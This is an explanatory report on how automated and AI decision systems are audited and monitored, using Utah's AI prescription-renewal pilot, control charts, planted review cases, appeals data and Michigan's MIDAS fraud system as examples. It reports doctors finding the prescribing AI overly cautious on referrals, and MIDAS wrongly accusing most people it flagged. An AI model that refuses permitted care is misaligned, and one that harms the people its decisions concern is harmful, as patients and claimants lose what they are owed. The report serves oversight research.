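The 72% measures only how often the AI approved a renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that when the first doctor didn't agree to a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. When doctors disagreed with a referral, they thought the AI had been too cautious. Across renewals and referrals, doctors agreed with the AI about 85% of the time (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%).

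The 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. If two doctors would each object to 20% of a program's renewals, independently of each other, at least one of them would still approve 96%.

A second opinion does show that some of the objections were debatable. Officials reported in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the licensing board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If that means about 91% of the time, the earlier formula implies that no AI could exceed 95.5% agreement with doctors who decide independently. Legion's 98% limit could then be out of reach unless psychiatric renewals are easier to agree on or the reviewers defer to the AI. A limit this high can reward a company for having deferential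 reviewers.

None of Doctronic's rates is above 98%, so on these figures it would have failed Legion's first stage. The company hasn't broken its own agreement, which contains no such limit.

### The figures to September

Doctronic reported 2,317 refill requests to the state from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from an October report by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. The AI thus completed under 26% of requests, far below the 72% for which it recommended renewal in the earlier results.

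The two percentages probably count different things. A request can end before the AI makes any recommendation, for instance if the patient fails the identity check, asks for a drug that isn't on the list, or gives up. The AI may also have become more cautious. The state would have to publish how many requests stopped at each step to separate these explanations. The difference also matters for patients, because a service that completes a quarter of requests improves access to care much less than one that completes three quarters.

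Doctronic still cites 97% agreement and reports no adverse events. But in 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, those 13 are more than 2% of them, enough to break a 98% limit even without any other disagreements. By contrast, about three months into the pilot, the company had rated every disagreement so far as "minor-to-moderate" risk or lower, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

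The lack of reported adverse events is weak evidence that the AI is safe. Even if the company would have heard of every one, fewer than 600 renewals can't rule out a true rate of 0.5%. Doctors also checked most or all of these renewals before they went out, so the record reflects the AI and the doctors together and can't show how safe the AI would be in the third stage, when doctors won't review most renewals.

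All the agreement figures so far come from Doctronic, whose own doctors did the reviewing. The state has started an independent evaluation with 10 volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. The volunteers have no obvious reason to favour the company, but doing more than rereading the disputed cases would take many hours of their time.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A joint letter to the board's chair, published on the American College of Physicians' website, adds that a refill request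 can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. They added that the board only advises the department and should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. They invited the board to review the pilot's data and future proposals, and the two have since set up a joint working group.

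The state's main argument holds only for the first stage. A doctor who approves each renewal can stop a bad one, but the agreement is designed to remove that doctor, and the board was mostly objecting to renewals without a doctor's approval. Full review also doesn't resolve the complaint about missing information, because the doctor relies largely on what the AI has collected.

### Renewing without the medical record

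Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably include blood tests, diagnoses or doctors' notes. Researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that rules can't escalate a case based on data missing from the system. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail since their last visit, a doctor with the record could see that in the test results, while the AI has to rely on the patient knowing about it and mentioning it.

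In a May 2026 memo, the state considered three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or arrange a free video appointment before renewing anything, require it to recommend these steps to patients and record why they declined, or change nothing. The office chose the second option, partly because the first would make access harder for people without a regular doctor, who are 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. But those people could have used the video appointment, so the first option would have excluded only patients who had no retrievable record and refused the free appointment.

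The memo also argues that other services renew drugs without a full record. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give an emergency refill based on their own files. The office concedes that this is an incomplete defence, because long-term illness is where changes in the record matter most, and long-term illness is what Doctronic's pilot covers. Its other argument, that the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most, conflicts with the memo's own proposals for drugs still on the list:

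- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.
- For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI should ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations before each refill, and send any "yes" to a doctor. Patients should also have current test results on file and see a doctor at about day 90, then twice a year.
- The AI should never renew short courses of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a doctor at day 60 and every three months after that.
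- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

These rules are sensible, and some in effect apply the strict option to a few drugs. According to its slides, the state has removed one drug, clarified the process for others and strengthened the requirements for records.

The slides also list changes to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company had claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was more. The office wanted both provisions removed for renewals. In August 2026, the JAMA Internal Medicine article still described terms that capped damages and required patients to use individual arbitration. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but it is of little use to patients if the terms block their claims.

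### The agreements of October 2026

Utah expanded the programme before Doctronic's first agreement had completed its one-year term. On 5 October 2026 the state presented agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other companies (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also names pilots by Nolla and August AI. The new projects include prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and have outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

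One of the systems is allowed to issue a patient's first prescription for acne, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). This is a bigger step than renewing a prescription, because a doctor has already examined the patient's problem and chosen the treatment before a renewal. With a first prescription, the reviewing doctor may be the only person who does either, so the state should have much stronger evidence before it lets doctors review these prescriptions after they are issued.

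## Auditing results and acting when they leave the limits

In the last stage of Utah's pilots, doctors will check only a sample of the AI's prescription renewals, after patients have received them. With so little routine review, nobody will notice a fall in quality unless they look for it, including in cases that raised no doubts at the time. They also have to act on what they find. US federal agencies had until April 2026 to put safeguards on their riskiest AI or stop using it, and many weren't ready.

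### What the log has to contain

An auditor should be able to reconstruct any decision months later, so the log should record the data the system received, the score it produced, the software version and the threshold in force that day. If a person reviewed the case, the log should also show who they were, which documents they opened, how long they took and what they changed.

Software version numbers are easy to leave out of a log. Suppose a hospital updates the software on half its scanners and then finds 12 missed cases, 11 of them from the updated machines. Without version numbers in the log, the hospital would not see that most of the misses came from the updated machines.

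The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the image or other input that produced a match, and the people who confirmed it. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many health uses, because a cancer missed at screening can take two years to appear.

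American agencies have more freedom to delete records. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, from August 2026, using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record, but an output or audit trail may become one if, for example, the agency relies on it to make a decision. Even then, agencies may destroy "intermediary" records once the document they led to exists. An agency that put fraud scores in this category could delete each score as soon as it had written the refusal letter. The guidance covers only records law, so other rules may require the agency to keep the score. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* that there is no "one size fits all" approach, so two agencies might treat the same kind of score differently.

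### Rechecking cases nobody referred

The organisation should recheck a random sample of the decisions the system makes alone, to estimate how often it is wrong. It should draw the sample after the decisions are final, so that nobody can handle the sampled cases with extra care.

If errors are rare, most of a simple random sample will be correct decisions. Auditors can find more errors by rechecking a larger share of the borderline cases, but then they have to weight the results:

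| Cases the AI decided alone | Number | Rechecked | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Borderline | 1,000 | 300 | 24 | 8% |

The auditors found 27 errors in 600 cases, which is 4.5%. But borderline cases make up half the sample and only a tenth of all decisions. The error rate was 8% in borderline cases and 1% in the rest, so the weighted estimate for all decisions is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%. If the limit is 2%, an auditor who forgets the weights will wrongly report a breach.

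### Control charts and running totals

One sample gives the error rate for one period. To notice a change, the organisation has to repeat the check and decide how bad a result must be before anyone acts. Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, introduced the control chart for this purpose in the 1920s.

Suppose the benefits office rechecks 100 random decisions a week and accepts an error rate of 2%. The usual alarm line is three standard deviations above the accepted rate:

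$$0.02 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{100}} \approx 0.062$$

Seven or more errors in a week trigger the alarm. If the true error rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs about once every five years. Because the chart uses only one week's errors at a time, it is slow to detect a moderate rise. If the rate doubles to 4%, the alarm takes about nine weeks on average to go off.

The cumulative-sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries the excess over from week to week:

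$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

$x_t$ is the number of errors in week $t$, and $k$ is an allowance. The office expects two errors a week at the accepted rate and five at a rate it would find intolerable, so it sets $k$ between them, at 3. It sets the alarm level at 5.

| Week | Errors in 100 cases | Errors minus 3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
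| 4 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 | **5 (alarm)** |

The control chart would not have triggered an alarm, since no week had seven errors. With these settings, the running total detects a doubling of the error rate to 4% in about five weeks on average and a rise to 5% in about three, with a false alarm roughly every four years. The total was last at zero in week 3, which suggests the trouble started in week 4, so the office should suspect everything from then on.

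A chart can't show a problem that doesn't affect the plotted number. NHS England found this while testing an AI tool that summarises hospital notes. The test was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, works with developers to see how device rules apply to AI. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) describes how the team added an invented disease to two weeks of artificial patient notes and charted the quality scores that a second language model gave the summaries.

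The scores didn't change when the notes included an unfamiliar disease, because the summariser could infer from context what it was and the disease was also unfamiliar to the scoring model. Completeness scores fell only after the team removed symptoms and other context from the notes. Part of the problem was that these scores varied widely even when the team ran the same notes 500 times. NHS England concluded that watching for unusual inputs and collecting user feedback quickly would work better than relying on the scores.

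### Planted cases

In a project related to its summariser, NHS England tracked "edit depth", the number of changes a clinician makes to a summary before accepting it. A falling edit depth, like a low override rate, can mean careless reviewers or a better AI.

Planted cases can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airport security has used them for decades. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A benefits office could take 60 old cases that the AI got wrong, change the names and mix them into the reviewers' queue over several months. If reviewers correct 24 of them, the catch rate is 40%, with a confidence interval from about 29% to 53%. Planting old cases that the AI got right would show how often reviewers overturn correct decisions.

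The errors planted in the review queue should be ones the AI has really made, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot. They should also be rare enough that the queue still feels normal. Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, and someone has to remove each one before it produces a letter or a payment. Disciplining reviewers for individual misses would be unwise, because they could protect themselves by overriding the AI whenever they were in doubt.

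### People nobody follows up

Checking a sample of decisions works only if someone can establish the right answer, and for refusals that may be impossible from the file. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If its software wrongly rejects everyone from one neighbourhood, the bank's records will show no errors there, because the only errors it can see are loans that went bad. Similarly, when a person is wrongly refused sick pay and gives up, the refusal is recorded as correct.

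A bank can check its software's refusals by lending to a small random group of the people the software would refuse. If 190 out of 200 repay, about the same share as among ordinary borrowers, the software isn't separating good risks from bad ones. A hospital can't treat people at random to see who was ill, but it can call back some of the patients it cleared or look for them later in a disease register. A benefits office can phone a sample of the people it refused and ask for the missing documents.

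Sometimes no amount of follow-up can show whether an AI was right. Eye2Gene, another AI Airlock participant, predicts which faulty gene is causing a patient's eye disease. Genetic tests are inconclusive in over 40% of these cases, so the AI could get worse on those patients without any monitoring system detecting it. Its accuracy on the other patients may be a poor guide to its accuracy on these, since cases that genetic tests can't resolve could well be harder for the AI too.

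### What appeals can measure

Appeals already recheck some refusals, and people often use the share that succeed as an error rate. KFF counted 3.2 million prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

As with the appeals in the nH Predict lawsuit, that doesn't mean 82% of all refusals were wrong. Counting every reversal as an error and every refusal upheld on appeal as correct, the possible range is

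$$\frac{\text{reversed}}{\text{all refusals}} \;\le\; \text{share wrong} \;\le\; \frac{\text{reversed} + \text{never appealed}}{\text{all refusals}}$$

which runs from 9.6% to 97.9%. Even the lower figure isn't certain, since some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that the insurer hadn't seen.

In a 2022 report, the health department's inspector general got a better answer by reviewing a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Of those requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. Given the sample size, the true share was probably between about 9% and 18%. This is far below 82%, but if it held for the 2023 total, insurers wrongly refused hundreds of thousands of requests that year.

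Reversal rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests, and the first is wrong in 50 cases and the second in 400. If patients win 40 of 50 appeals against the first and 80 of 100 against the second, both insurers have a reversal rate of 80%, although the second made eight times as many mistakes. Appeals are more useful for deciding which refusals to investigate. If five successful appeals in a month involve the same billing code, someone should check every refusal with that code.

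### From one wrong case to a stopped system

An organisation should decide in advance what each kind of finding will lead to, because stopping a system is expensive and a manager under pressure can always ask for another week of data. The benefits office might use a plan like this:

| Finding | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong refusal | Correct it and search the log for similar cases | The clerk |
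| Several with the same cause | Add a hard stop or lower the referral threshold | The team manager |
| The running total reaches 5 | Have a person review every refusal | The head of the service |
| No cause found in two weeks, or someone is seriously harmed | Suspend the system or return to an earlier version | The head of the service or the safety officer |
| Any suspension | Decide the suspect refusals again and repay people | The head of the service |

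Restarting should require more authority than stopping, and a fresh sample that meets the limit.

An agency may not have enough staff to review every case. In the earlier example, an office with 2,000 cases a day needed ten clerks to review the riskiest 300. Reviewing all of them at 12 minutes each would take 67 clerks. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called human review "untenable". An agency in this position can't promise to switch to full human review. It could let approvals continue and hold the refusals, which would cost money but wouldn't leave anyone wrongly without support unless the hold lasted a long time.

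Returning to the old way of working can also be hard. Participants at an AI Airlock workshop in February 2026 warned that staffing and routines change around a system until nobody can go back, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. Running the office without the software for one day every few months would show whether staff can still work without it.

Correcting past decisions is the step organisations are most likely to skip. In the running-total example, the office would start with refusals from week 4, then work backwards until it found a week with a normal error rate. It should contact the people affected itself, because if it waits for them to apply, it will mostly hear from the kind of people who appeal.

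### Reporting failures to someone outside

Some failures should go beyond the organisation that had them. Victorian Department of Health's *Roles, Responsibilities and Escalation Pathways for AI in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) tells public hospitals in the Australian state where to report each kind:

| Event | Report to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to an unexpected death, permanent harm or a similarly serious event | Safer Care Victoria, the state's safety agency | None given |
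| AI appears to be an unregistered medical device | The national device regulator | None given |
| Significant IT failure | The health department's incident team | Within the hour |
| Security intrusion of any severity | The same team | As soon as anyone suspects it |
| Patient safety event without serious harm, or a risk that hasn't hurt anyone | Nobody outside the hospital | None |

Hospitals must review the less serious safety events themselves. But if AI at three hospitals misses the same early sign of disease, each hospital may see only one odd case that looks harmless, and none may learn of the others. The repeated diagnostic error might never be reported, even though a minor hacking attempt must be reported at once.

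The Victorian Department of Health's *Governance Models for AI Solutions in Victorian Public Health Services* requires each hospital to keep monitoring its AI and to reassess it after a major change or when staff find a new use for it. Each hospital must also plan how clinics will carry on if it withdraws a system. Neither document gives an error rate at which a hospital should withdraw one.

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect data on each system's performance throughout its life. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them. If an organisation has reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten days if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread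 breaches and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties will start with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but it doesn't mention error rates. If wrongful refusals at a benefits office rise from 2% to 5%, lawyers could argue about whether the rise counts as a serious incident. For medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, the Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

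### Changes agreed in advance

When a limit is broken, fixing the software may be the best remedy, but a medical device normally needs a new authorisation after a significant change. To avoid this delay, the FDA developed the predetermined change control plan, which US law has recognised since 2022. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how they could affect patients. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes later without another authorisation.

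Each change has to meet acceptance criteria set beforehand. For example, a plan might let a company release a retrained version of its eye-screening software only if the whole confidence interval for its sensitivity is above 85% on new patients and no age group does worse than before. Changing what the device is for always needs a new application.

NHS England tried out such a plan for its summariser by replacing the underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One condition was that no quality score should become significantly worse. Summaries became more complete and concise but less readable, so the replacement failed that condition. NHS England treated the result as something for people to interpret, which is sensible in an experiment. But an acceptance criterion gives little protection in a real plan if people can reinterpret it after seeing the result.

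The summariser may not qualify for a plan. Draft UK regulations published in 2026 allow such plans only for devices that an outside body has to approve, and NHS England intends to self-certify the summariser as low-risk.

Workshop participants also worried about small changes adding up. As in non-inferiority trials, the remedy is to compare every version with the original.

### What the AI Airlock found about monitoring

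MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) draws on seven products, including the summariser, and warns against treating human review as a "fixed" safety control, because users may check less carefully as they come to trust a system. TORTUS, which writes up consultations for doctors, had a precision of 0.989 in real use, so a doctor could go a long time without seeing an invented detail. The report recommends monitoring the quality of human review like any other safeguard. It doesn't measure how quickly review declines, and the point about TORTUS came from a workshop discussion.

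Tests before launch also did not reliably predict results in clinics. TORTUS had a filter to stop users from giving the AI instructions outside its purpose. The filter worked well in simulations with many such instructions, but made no significant difference in clinics, where doctors rarely gave them.

Statistical tests can detect changes too small to matter to patients and miss changes that do matter. A national service making a million decisions a month can detect a rise in its error rate from 1% to 1.03%. A clinic with 200 patients a month can't be sure from one month's data that its rate has doubled, because at 1% it would expect two errors and would see four or more by chance about one month in seven. It would have to combine several months of data or share results with other clinics. The MHRA wants companies to justify their alarm levels on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

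None of this is binding yet. MHRA published its findings in June and the case studies in July on its page *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 programme report* (2026), which states that they aren't formal guidance. The next phase focuses on monitoring devices after launch, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock* page.

### After the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* draws on enquiries to 28 agencies about how they had met M-25-21's requirements for high-impact AI. The main responses were:

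| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported that they had complied | Veterans Affairs (90 uses), Labor (one), NASA (one) |
| Retired uses or moved them back to an earlier stage | Veterans Affairs (four), State (one) |
| Reclassified uses as not high-impact | Energy (two), Environmental Protection Agency (one) |
| Published a list without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Posted no update and didn't respond | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation |

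NASA reported compliance, but its own list showed that it was still developing a way to monitor its one high-impact system and hadn't finished the independent review. Some of the reclassifications look reasonable, though. The two at the Energy Department were Microsoft Copilot products, which seem unlikely to be the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

FedScoop found one waiver in use, also at the Energy Department. It excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool didn't need the waiver. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to disclose waivers, and they have little reason to use one if reclassifying a system removes every requirement.

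Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in late July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department filled in most of the safeguards for its more than 50 high-impact uses. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the requirements, although the reader had been operating since September 2025.

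ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond since 2019. That protects people in future, but FedScoop mentions no review of the decisions that relied on seven years of scores. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE still weren't meeting even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

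Federal agencies classed 445 AI uses as high-impact, according to Government Executive (2026). FedScoop puts this at 12% of the 2025 list, compared with about 16% in the equivalent categories a year earlier. The definition had changed, so the fall doesn't prove that agencies were avoiding the label. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' compilation of the lists, found that for each safeguard, about seven in ten agencies had stated nothing, though they may have safeguards they didn't report.

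The share could fall further. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that most AI used in hiring isn't high-impact, even when it evaluates applicants. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) explains the office's reasoning that AI generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting its work. That could be true of a careful official, but once an agency has classed a tool as not high-impact, it no longer has to test or monitor it, so it may never collect evidence of whether officials review anything independently.

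Whether an AI system counts as high-impact can depend on who classifies it, as a dispute at the Small Business Administration shows. The agency had listed no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general identified a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the public lists, and concluded that it was high-impact. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that managers had said it wasn't, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency has since agreed to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

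### Fines from data protection authorities

European data protection authorities can punish organisations that don't audit themselves. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had refused credit card applications from people with good credit. It fined the company for not properly explaining the decisions when the customers asked about them. The authority didn't publish an error rate, and the company could have made the same refusals legally if it had explained them and met the GDPR's other conditions.

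In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million. Foodinho used algorithms to rate riders and allocate their work, and the authority found that it hadn't done enough to ensure that the results were accurate and fair. The authority also ordered the company to let riders obtain human intervention. Such cases mostly begin with complaints, so this kind of enforcement works least well when people don't know that software refused them.

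### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's MIDAS system ran without human review from October 2013 until August 2015. It looked for differences between what workers and employers had reported. One fault was that it spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who worked for a month and then lost their job could appear to have hidden two months of income.

The system then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply in time, it found them guilty. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest. The 93% error rate comes from the state's re-examination of about 22,000 automated findings. The state repaid about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

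The system ran for 22 months because no error rate would have triggered a stop. The agency treated people who didn't respond as guilty, so wrongful accusations looked like successes in its records. The penalties brought in a lot of money, which could also be mistaken for success.

Several of the usual checks would have failed too. A control chart based on the system's own history would have shown a steady line, because MIDAS was badly wrong from the start. Planted cases test human reviewers, and nobody reviewed the automated findings. Appeals would have come from only a minority of the accused, many of whom learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund.

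A random sample would have caught the errors in the first month. If an investigator had phoned 20 of the accused and checked their payslips, about 19 of the findings would have proved wrong. Even at two hours a case, this would have taken one person a week.
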